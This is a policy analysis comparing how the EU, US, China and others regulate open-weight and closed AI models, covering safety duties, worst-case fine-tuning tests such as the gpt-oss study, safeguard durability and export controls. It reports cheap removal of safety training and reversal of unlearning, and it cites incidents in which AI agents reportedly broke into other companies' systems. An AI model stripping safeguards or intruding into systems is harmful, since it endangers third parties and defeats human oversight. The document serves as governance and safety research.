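The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It might not, because its definition excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. It is not yet clear how the Commission would handle a comparable case involving an open-weight model.

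### How other jurisdictions draw the line

Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other "middle powers", which they define as places with influence over AI but no leading developer of their own. Seventeen of the 20 define general-purpose AI or something close to it, and 15 of those rely on a written description, the type of content the model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger, which can be a compute figure, and a power to designate particular models.

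A description such as "AI that generates text or images" covers open-weight and closed models equally, and it still covers distilled models. But it also covers thousands of weak models, so it works only for light duties. Most of these definitions have little legal force. Only five of the 20 binding instruments in the sample define the class of models.

Many of the definitions also leave it unclear whether a rule applies to the model or to a product built on it. If the duty falls on whoever runs the product, a hospital using a downloaded open-weight model may have to do work that an API customer could ask its supplier to do. In the mapping, slightly more testing provisions apply to organisations that deploy AI (43) than to those that provide it (40).

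The 20 places are not a representative sample, and the mapping's categories come partly from the EU's own law, which helps the EU score well. The choice of categories has less effect on the finding that few countries use thresholds, because the researchers recorded each definition's method separately.

In the United States, the main laws on the most advanced models come from the states. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The efficient model in the worked example would use less than 5 per cent of California's threshold. The law reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million, so a small laboratory could publish a very powerful model and face only the lighter duties.

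New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it added models distilled from a covered model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. That clause addressed the gap in the EU's counting method. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. Neither state's definition of a covered model depended on whether the developer published the weights.

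### Subsidy, correction or loophole

The EU gives two reasons for easing its paperwork requirements for open-source developers. The first is that open models support research and economic growth, which is an argument for a subsidy. The second is that publishing a model already provides much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to achieve. On that view, the relief corrects an unequal burden, because open-source developers would otherwise have to provide similar information twice.

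The second reason justifies only part of the relief. A company building on a published model can inspect and test it, so it has less need for the developer's documents. But the technical file for the authorities also covers how the developer trained and tested the model, which can't be learned from the weights. The Commission keeps the copyright and training-data duties for open models for the same reason. The exemption from appointing an EU representative also has little to do with transparency. It saves foreign developers money but leaves regulators without a local contact.

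Özcan and colleagues urge the AI Office to prevent the Act from creating a two-tier system, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open-weight ones get minimal oversight. The text of the Act doesn't create that system, because open-weight models lose their exemptions once the safety duties apply. Enforcement could still create it if the Commission found closed developers easier to investigate, or if capable open-weight models stayed below the compute threshold more often than closed ones.

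The open-source relief is therefore partly a correction and partly a modest advantage for open models. The more serious loophole is in the systemic-risk threshold. A capable model that falls outside the systemic-risk category avoids the safety duties whether it is open or closed, but if it is open, nobody can withdraw it after the mistake is discovered. Abolishing the relief would not fix this, because it would only add paperwork for models that the Act would still not require anyone to test for systemic risks.

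## Safety duties before and after release

Most rules for advanced AI give developers some version of eight duties: assess the risks, test for dangerous abilities, protect the weights, monitor use, cut off abusers, fix flaws, report incidents and withdraw a model that proves too dangerous. Open-weight developers can do the pre-release work as well as closed developers can, and they may have to do more of it. After release, they can do only a small part of what closed developers can.

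Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to adapt these duties to open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and has a commercial interest in keeping open release possible. They searched an earlier framework for advanced models for measures that depend on the developer keeping control. For medium-risk models, that framework relied on checking customers' identities, filtering API traffic and overseeing where people use the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses all of these safeguards.

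### The eight duties compared

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer | What is impossible after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Judges the model as it will run, safeguards included | Judges every version that others could make from the weights | Reversing the decision to publish |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Tests before launch and again while the model is in use | Tests before publication, with the safeguards removed | Restricting the model after a worrying late result |
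| Weight security | Guards the weights for as long as it has them | Guards them until publication | Keeping the published weights from anyone |
| Use monitoring | Searches its own logs | Watches its own API and publicly posted copies | Seeing what people do with private copies |
| Cutting off abusers | Closes accounts | Closes accounts on its own API | Stopping someone who has a copy |
| Patching | Changes the model for every user at once | Publishes a corrected version | Making people install it |
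| Incident reporting | Reports what its logs and customers reveal | Reports what outsiders tell it | Reconstructing an incident from central logs |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Closes its own service and asks hosts to delete the files | Recalling the copies |

Tse and colleagues argue that risk assessments should count an open-weight model as too dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and a closed developer's safeguards stop 950 of them. If the developer published the weights, all 1,000 might succeed. For the two releases to do the same total harm, each misuse of the open-weight model would have to do a twentieth of the damage. If the safeguards stopped only 500 people, each misuse of the open-weight model would have to do half the damage. How much stricter the limit for open weights should be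 therefore depends on how well closed safeguards work, and closed developers with weak safeguards can't claim much extra leeway.

This reasoning doesn't extend to every risk. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. For loss of control, the same limit could apply to open-weight and closed models.

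They also want the limit to depend on how well a society can absorb the harm, for instance through good cybersecurity or screening of DNA orders. This is awkward for an international agreement because a closed developer can hold a model back from countries that are not ready for it, whereas published weights reach all countries at once. Negotiators would have to decide which countries' readiness should set the limit.

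Open-weight developers have a lighter duty to secure their weights, but security still matters before release because a thief could publish the weights before testing is finished. Thorough testing also creates harmful versions of the model that the developer has to guard permanently. OpenAI trained versions of its gpt-oss model to be as harmful as possible to learn how dangerous it could become, and did not release those weights.

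Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring through indirect signs. A developer can study abuse of comparable closed services, inspect the altered versions that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with other developers. It can also build a watermark into the model's output or a fingerprint into its weights, which may help investigators trace a copy to its source, though people can remove both with some effort. These methods may show what kinds of misuse are common, but they will rarely identify the person responsible.

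Developers can report only the incidents they notice, so incident reporting depends on monitoring. The EU's code of practice expects open-weight developers to report serious incidents if their models carry systemic risk, but most of what these developers know about incidents will come from victims, researchers and journalists. A regulator that simply counted reports could wrongly conclude that open-weight models were safer.

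Logs don't guarantee prompt disclosure either. MacCarthy (2026) describes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* how Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model to the public. A rule could require every developer to report an incident within a fixed time of learning about it, and to give outsiders an address for reporting incidents. Both kinds of developer could comply at similar cost.

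### Testing a model without its safeguards

Developers often check a model's safety by sending it dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses. This test is a reasonable start for a closed model, because an attacker will meet the same refusals. For an open-weight model, the test measures a safeguard that the attacker can remove.

Safety training can be very cheap to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues did so with ten examples for less than $0.20, and an AISI finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that refusals can hide what a model is capable of. The released version scored about zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it beat the human experts' score of roughly 20 per cent.

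The gap between what a model can do with and without its safeguards may also grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap is wider in larger models. If so, tests with the safeguards on will become more misleading as open-weight models improve.

Qi and colleagues ran their cheap attack on a closed model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning API, so a rule should assume that closed models can lose their safeguards too. It could require every developer to test the most dangerous version of its model that a determined outsider could obtain. A closed developer that offers no fine-tuning would try to trick the model into answering harmful requests. One that sells fine-tuning would also try to remove the safeguards through that service, with its usual checks in place. An open-weight developer would retrain the weights without any such checks.

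Open-weight developers would face the hardest and most expensive test under this rule. But closed developers have to pay for monitoring and enforcement for as long as they sell the model, and open-weight developers mostly don't. The total costs might be similar, though nobody seems to have measured them.

### How dangerous OpenAI could make gpt-oss

The best-known test of this kind preceded the release of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with skilled engineers, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not have built an equally good model from scratch.

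The OpenAI researchers then acted as attackers, using gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. They also tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory instructions with mistakes inserted by another model. For hacking, they used 264 competition challenges, which require the player to break a program's security to find hidden text.

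They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

| Area | Compared with closed o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the most capable, often by little | Below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions |
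| Biology, outside tests | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser | – |
| Hacking | Equal or worse on every test | Not compared | Solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

Hacking practice made little difference. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, but would probably set off alarms on a live system.

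OpenAI reasoned that the worst version of gpt-oss was below the "High" level of danger, and that other open-weight models were already almost as capable in biology. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area.

The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a better-prepared attacker might do more. But the researchers also compared their retrained model with rival open-weight models that nobody had retrained, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was.

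Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object less to the tests than to OpenAI choosing the standard and applying it to its own model. The non-profit SecureBio helped run the outside biology tests, but no outsider could stop the release. Petropoulos and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. A voluntary test puts a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors skip it.

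The reassuring result from OpenAI's 2025 study can't be applied to newer models. No model in that study solved a simulated network unaided, but a year later Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The change is large enough to take seriously even though the two simulations were different.

No leading open-weight release of 2026 seems to have a published equivalent of the gpt-oss study. AISI and CAISI published their first findings on Kimi K3 before outsiders could retrain it, so they tested the model as Moonshot served it. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but do not describe what the partners tried. Tse and colleagues call testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases, and still cite the gpt-oss study as their example.

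Cost may be part of the reason. Moonshot or Amazon can afford to spend a million dollars or more attacking its own model, but a university can't. Government institutes such as AISI could run the test for smaller developers, which would make a common testing duty much easier to meet.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Developers can't stop people from retraining a published model, so some try to leave little dangerous knowledge in it to recover. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it.

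O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

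Filtering removed dangerous knowledge from the models, but they could still use such information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An attacker who found a dangerous document could therefore still use a filtered model to explain it. The filtered models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, so the experiment couldn't test whether a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science it had learned.

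Weak filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous biological material from the gpt-oss training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology. Both OpenAI's light filtering and the much stricter *Deep Ignorance* approach would comply with a rule that only required developers to "filter dangerous data".

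Other safeguards have a worse record or remain largely untested, as Tse and colleagues describe:

| Safeguard | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Strong resistance to later retraining | The model can use dangerous material that someone supplies |
| Tamper-resistant training, which aims to make safeguards hard to train away | Removing the safeguards would take far more than a few steps of fine-tuning | Promising, but researchers have struggled to make it robust |
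| Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training | Makes the knowledge harder to reach | As few as ten unrelated training examples have brought it back |
| Separate modules, which the developer leaves out of the release | Dangerous abilities stay with the developer | Researchers have shown this only in small models |
| Guard models, which screen requests and answers | Fewer accidents and less casual misuse | Anyone running the model can switch them off |
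| Encrypted weights or locked chips | The model would run only with authorisation | Nobody has shown this with the largest models |

Some published results for these safeguards may also be too optimistic. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that common durability tests can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. An outside team trying to break a safeguard is likely to test it more reliably than the team that built it.

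At the end of 2026, filtering training data is one of the strongest defences available for open weights, but Tse and colleagues still advise against relying on it alone. It probably works better for biology than for hacking. Some dangerous biology depends on specialised facts that few users need, so removing them makes the model little less useful, whereas hacking relies on programming skills that ordinary customers want. The gpt-oss study is consistent with this, since the model was weak at hacking mainly because it was a poor agent in general. Developers have worked hard to improve their agents since then, and those improvements help with hacking even when the training data is filtered.

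Suppose a rule allowed developers to publish a highly capable model only if its safeguards survived retraining. Developers would have a plausible way to comply for biological risks, at least with smaller models, but for cyber risks the rule would currently amount to a ban on publishing any highly capable model.

### Duties for hosts, cloud companies and deployers

The developer of a closed model usually trains it, runs it and sells access to it. With an open-weight model, different companies may do each of these, and some of them have controls that the original developer has given up. A rule could place the duties that apply after release on those companies.

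Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope distribute the model files. They could require safety documents for powerful models, check the identity of people who download them, and remove versions with their safeguards stripped out. The number of models would make this difficult. Gomes reports that Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, and Petropoulos and colleagues found hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss alone. Tse and colleagues note that a model's use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Even after a site deletes a file, a determined user can still get it through a torrent.

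Cloud companies have more control over the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. MacCarthy argues that a government could enforce a ban on a dangerous open-weight model through hosting sites and the big cloud providers. He compares this to gun control, which he says makes the public safer even though some criminals evade it. The argument is fairly strong for a model as large as Kimi K3 but much weaker for one that fits on a laptop. It also doesn't apply to cloud companies in countries outside the agreement, as MacCarthy acknowledges.

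Cloud companies' duties would also have to depend on what they sell. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own API receives every request, so it can monitor customers, close accounts and install fixes much as a closed developer can. A company that only rents out computers may not know which model a customer is running, and finding out could mean looking at private data. A rule that placed the duty to monitor on whoever runs a model for other people would treat Anthropic's API and a cloud company's Kimi K3 service alike, but it would not cover people who run the model for themselves.

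An agreement could require deployers, the firms that build a model into a product or use it in their work, to retest the model after fine-tuning, keep a guard model switched on and install security updates. This would prevent some accidents, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, but the cost would fall on users.

Legal liability would give these firms a reason to take care. Gomes notes that the EU's revised product-liability directive can make those who deploy a modified model liable for it. Liability works best against identifiable companies with money to lose, and it does little to deter anonymous criminals.

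Liability can also work as a hidden ban. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Few companies could honestly guarantee that any large model, open or closed, is secure, so many would probably have stopped offering Chinese models. The order would not have covered American open-weight models, because it singled out models by origin.

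Governments have not settled who should be responsible for harm caused by a published model that someone else has modified. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called on developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, state prohibited uses and tell users what security responsibilities they take on when they download a model. The Chinese government might therefore accept an agreement that places some duties on parties other than the original developer, although TC260 has proposed much less than monitoring or liability.

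### The American review that left out open models

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The review reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order's text rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing system.

The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Federal agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to cover, and the director of the National Security Agency has a leading role in the test, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking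 to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

The detailed terms are in a separate framework that the White House has kept secret. Most public information about it comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August or heard about them. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the developer would limit which employees could use the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who had access. Three people gave Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett the same account of the exemption for open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

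Axios also reported a clause under which nothing in the framework should restrict open models after release. That clause alone would still allow the government to test an open-weight model before publication. The exemption comes instead from the definition of a covered model. If an American company sold API access before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, it is unclear whether the government would treat the model as closed at that point. If not, a company might avoid the review just by promising to publish the weights later.

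Supporters of the exemption have a good practical point about China, whose laboratories have little reason to hand unreleased models to the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary American review "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. But the point about China doesn't explain why American open-weight developers should be exempt as well.

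The order calls for tests of hacking ability, and the results would remain useful after someone had removed a model's safeguards. Another defence, that removable safeguards make testing pointless, would be a serious objection if the government were testing whether models refuse harmful requests. The hacking results would arguably be more useful for an open-weight model, because the days before publication are the last chance to delay it or to warn the people who maintain vulnerable software.

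Cost is a better argument for exempting open models. A month's delay and a secure facility would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could be a major one for a start-up. Some officials also see open models as a check on the large closed companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes the developer's business plan matter more than the model's behaviour. After Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems, Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported terms, the review could have covered the closed 1.1 but not the open-weight 1.2. MacCarthy also thinks Washington is giving up bargaining power. If it made safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, Chinese developers would have a reason to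 cooperate. But that would require a mandatory system, and probably a new law.

The exemption may not help the developers it spares. Officials worried that businesses would hesitate to use open models if only closed ones could get government approval, according to 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report. But they also recognised that up to 30 days of testing could slow open developers down. Those developers had little chance to argue either side because the White House largely left them out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open models, did take part in the August meetings.

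The White House began to reconsider on the day of the briefings, when officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open-weight models (first reported by Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). A week later, an official told WIRED that open models would join within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In mid-October, the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed its coverage as an unanswered question.

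Open-weight models may be close to the level the official described. On Epoch AI's October cyber scores, GLM-5.3 fell just short of GPT-5.5. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the leading open-weight model on general ability. Both open-weight models are Chinese, so they would probably stay outside the review. Amazon's Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months, so an American developer could reach the threshold during 2027.

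## Export controls and the exemption for published technology

Governments also use *export controls*, which are rules on what may cross a border, to restrict where a model may be sent. Cremean (2026) counts services, technology and information among the things these rules cover. Most export controls exempt technology that is already public. A developer may therefore need a licence to send private weights abroad, but anyone can send the same weights abroad once they are public. An international agreement that copied this exemption would treat open-weight and closed developers differently.

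### What the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves free

The main precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" items). The members agree by consensus on lists of items to control, and each country decides under its own law which exports to license. The United States, Russia, India and most of Europe belong, but China does not. The lists have no known entry for AI model weights.

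Two general notes limit the control lists. The technology note exempts basic scientific research and any technology "in the public domain". The software note exempts public-domain software and most software sold in shops to the general public. Technology or software is in the public domain if its owner has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright alone doesn't count as a restriction.

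Weights that anyone may download and pass on fit this definition easily, but a gated download may not, because the developer chooses who gets the weights and can forbid recipients to share them. So if a country controlled weights and kept the usual exemption, it would favour the less careful release. A developer that vetted foreign researchers might need a licence, while one that posted the same weights for everyone would not.

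The exemption has let scientists publish papers and programmers share code across borders without asking permission. It also saves officials from trying to control files that anyone can copy. But it lets the owner of a controlled technology end the control by publishing the technology. This rarely matters for jet engines, because no manufacturer wants to give its designs away, but open-weight developers publish their weights as part of their business.

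### How the encryption disputes ended

Encryption software tested the exemption in the 1990s. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1994 officials told the engineer Phil Karn that he could send the book *Applied Cryptography* abroad without a licence but needed one for a floppy disk holding source code printed in it.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. The department told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued. At the end of 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules but kept the licence requirement. The new rules treated putting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate steps to keep them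 out.

Bernstein won in the trial court. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with him. They held that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to the courts. The appeal court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case.

The government changed the rules before the larger panel of judges could decide the case. From January 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code online without a licence, as long as they sent officials a copy or the web address by the time they published it. The case ended in 2003 without a ruling from the larger panel or the Supreme Court. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods.

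Wassenaar's members had reached their own compromise in December 1998. For the most common type of encryption, they freed products with keys of up to 56 bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. They also limited the exemption for programs sold in shops to encryption of up to 64 bits, but left the public-domain exemption alone. Until they dropped the 64-bit limit in 2000, a shop-bought program with a 128-bit key was on the control list, while a free program of the same strength that anyone could copy was not. Closed AI developers could similarly complain today that models with the same abilities face different rules because of how their developers release them.

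The compromise held partly because the controls were achieving little. By the late 1990s, companies in dozens of countries sold comparable products, and a good programmer could rebuild an encryption method from a published paper. Most users also wanted encryption for protection, for instance when shopping online. By contrast, rebuilding a leading AI model from a paper takes enormous computing power, and the same model can help attackers as well as defenders. Controls on unpublished weights are therefore more practical than controls on encryption were, but only while the capability lag lasts.

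### The American rule of January 2025

The Biden administration made the first serious attempt to control the export of model weights in January 2025. The newsletter AI Central describes its rule as mainly a global licensing system for advanced chips, but the rule also created a category for model weights, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers needed a licence to send those weights abroad, with exceptions for many companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries.

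The rule exempted published weights completely. The Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish outweighed the risks. Gomes calls the result a paradox, because the controls applied to a narrow class of models and did not restrict most open development.

In January 2025 the exemption made little difference. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. The exemption would have mattered more as open-weight developers trained larger models.

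The department also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if their training had crossed the threshold. It made sense not to control an ability that anyone could download, but each strong open release would have shrunk the set of closed models under control. If the rule had survived and officials had measured power as Raschka does, it might now cover only closed models released in the past three months or so.

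The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, days before most companies had to start complying, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

A year later, the same administration went much further in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the order required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. A developer exported a model under the 2025 rule by moving its weights, but under the June order by letting a foreigner use it, even if the weights never left an American data centre.

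### China's draft of October 2026

China took the opposite view of access. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to the national catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the proposals cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites, apps or online software services.

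ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) distinguishes between letting people use a service and transferring the technology behind it. A German company could send requests to a restricted model in Shanghai without anyone in China needing a licence, but the controls could apply if the developer put the same model on a server in Frankfurt.

The ministries would sort models partly by the data used to train them and partly by how powerful they are. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises an explanation by 玉渊谭天, the social-media account linked to the state broadcaster:

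| Type of model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal class of data | Export banned |
| Models of any size trained on "important data", the next class down | Export restricted |
| Agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Export banned |
| Other agents above a set level of performance | Export restricted |

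The catalogue also sets three thresholds for large models: training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability that ranks in the world's top ten. The parameter test could catch a model that the compute test would miss. If a sparse model the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens (both invented figures), its training would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 9 per cent of the compute threshold.

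A model that meets the top-ten test could later fail it without changing, if other developers released enough better models. Open-weight models held fifth to eighth place on Artificial Analysis's general index in September, so several leading Chinese releases would probably have met a test of this kind.

The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. The ministry also promised simplified licences for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas.

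The ministry said it wanted to stop people misusing AI, for instance through systems that autonomously write and alter malicious software. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) suggests other motives. It cites the trade scholar Cui Fan, who says regular updates help stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. A government could write much the same list to protect the public from hacking tools or to protect a commercial lead, so the list alone can't show which motive matters more.

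The public could comment until 15 November. No final catalogue is known to have followed by early December, so an interim duty that began on the day of the announcement still applies. Until a final catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

### Whom each rule favours

The American and Chinese rules differ most in how they treat publication and API access.

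| Event | US rule, January 2025 (dropped) | US order, June 2026 (withdrawn) | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sends private weights abroad | Licence above the threshold | Licence, for two named models | Licence or ban for listed models |
| Foreign customer uses the model through an API | Free | Licence, for the same two models | Free |
| Someone shares weights that are already public | Free | Did not arise | Free |
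| Developer publishes new weights | Free | Did not arise | Registration for now, and possibly a licence later |

The 2025 American rule favoured open-weight developers. It would have burdened closed developers, who were already trying to keep their weights from spreading, whenever they wanted to store weights in a foreign data centre closer to their customers. A developer with an equally powerful model could have avoided this burden by publishing its weights.

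Extending the licence requirement to open weights would have solved that problem by ending open release. An article in Just Security, an American forum on law and security policy, argues that export controls would force open-weight developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access". It adds that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The first point is hard to answer, since a developer that must screen every recipient can't let everyone download the model. The point about domestic misuse also applies to closed models under export control, because licensing foreigners' access doesn't prevent misuse by Americans.

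China's draft mostly favours closed developers. A company that keeps its weights in China can sell access worldwide without an export licence, however powerful its model. A company that publishes the weights of an equally powerful model may have to apply for one first, and might be refused. Simplified licences would reduce this difference but probably not remove it.

The advantage is smaller in practice because many Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, lack the computing power to serve foreign customers from China. If such a company rented servers abroad to run its own API, it would be deploying the model overseas, which the draft covers. The promised easier licences would help a company that owns its overseas computing centre but might not help one that rents.

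Each government has aimed its rules at what its own leading laboratories hold. The best American models are closed, so the United States controlled closed weights and later access to them. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so China's draft matters most for decisions to publish. Neither government wrote its rules to treat open-weight and closed models fairly. Combining the two lists would subject developers of both kinds to both governments' controls, but it would not make a neutral treaty.

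Foreign users of Chinese models have more at stake in the draft than in the dropped American rule. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a forced retreat from openness since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet the releases have continued. Thorbecke (2026) concludes in the Straits Times article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting the outflow continue while making clear that it can stop it. This fits the preference for tiered control of releases that Cheung and Wang (2026) described in August in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

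Washington would also have to consider who would benefit from restricting American open weights alone. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the world's users towards Chinese models. The argument is plausible while strong Chinese models remain free to download, but it would be weaker if Beijing used its new powers to withhold the best ones.

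### Whether first publication is an export

Exempting technology that is "already public" doesn't settle whether the act of publishing it is an export. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finishes a model that meets the top-ten test and plans to post the weights on 1 April. Emailing them to a company in Singapore on 31 March is clearly an export, because they are still private. Once they are public, anyone may send them anywhere, but the exemption leaves the status of the upload itself unclear.

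The exemption could be read in two ways. If officials treat the upload as the act that puts the weights in the public domain, the developer never needs a licence, and the control applies only to developers that don't publish. If officials treat the upload as a transfer of technology that was still private when it began, the developer of any powerful model needs a licence before releasing the weights, and the exemption protects only those who share them afterwards.

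China seems to be taking the stricter view. The ministry has promised simplified licences for open-source exports, which it would hardly need to do if every open-source release were exempt. Its interim rules also require registration when a company authorises people abroad to use Chinese technology, as an open-source licence does.

The first reported registrations support this reading. On 22 October, 玉渊谭天 said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained rights to release models openly and license them overseas. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that MiniMax's registration covers some recently released models and some unreleased ones. If first publication were exempt, MiniMax would have had little reason, except perhaps caution, to register the open release of future models.

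It is less clear whether registering amounts to getting permission. In its notice, the ministry asks companies to submit information and doesn't mention waiting for approval. Yet the account refers to companies obtaining "rights", and AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes state approval. A company that expects to need a licence next year may treat a filing as a request for permission anyway.

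The registration form fits a sale much better than an open release, because a company has to name the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. A publisher of open weights could truthfully write that anyone in any country could get the model for free, and that its uses were unknown. Officials could still learn from the form that a powerful model was about to be released, but not who would get it.

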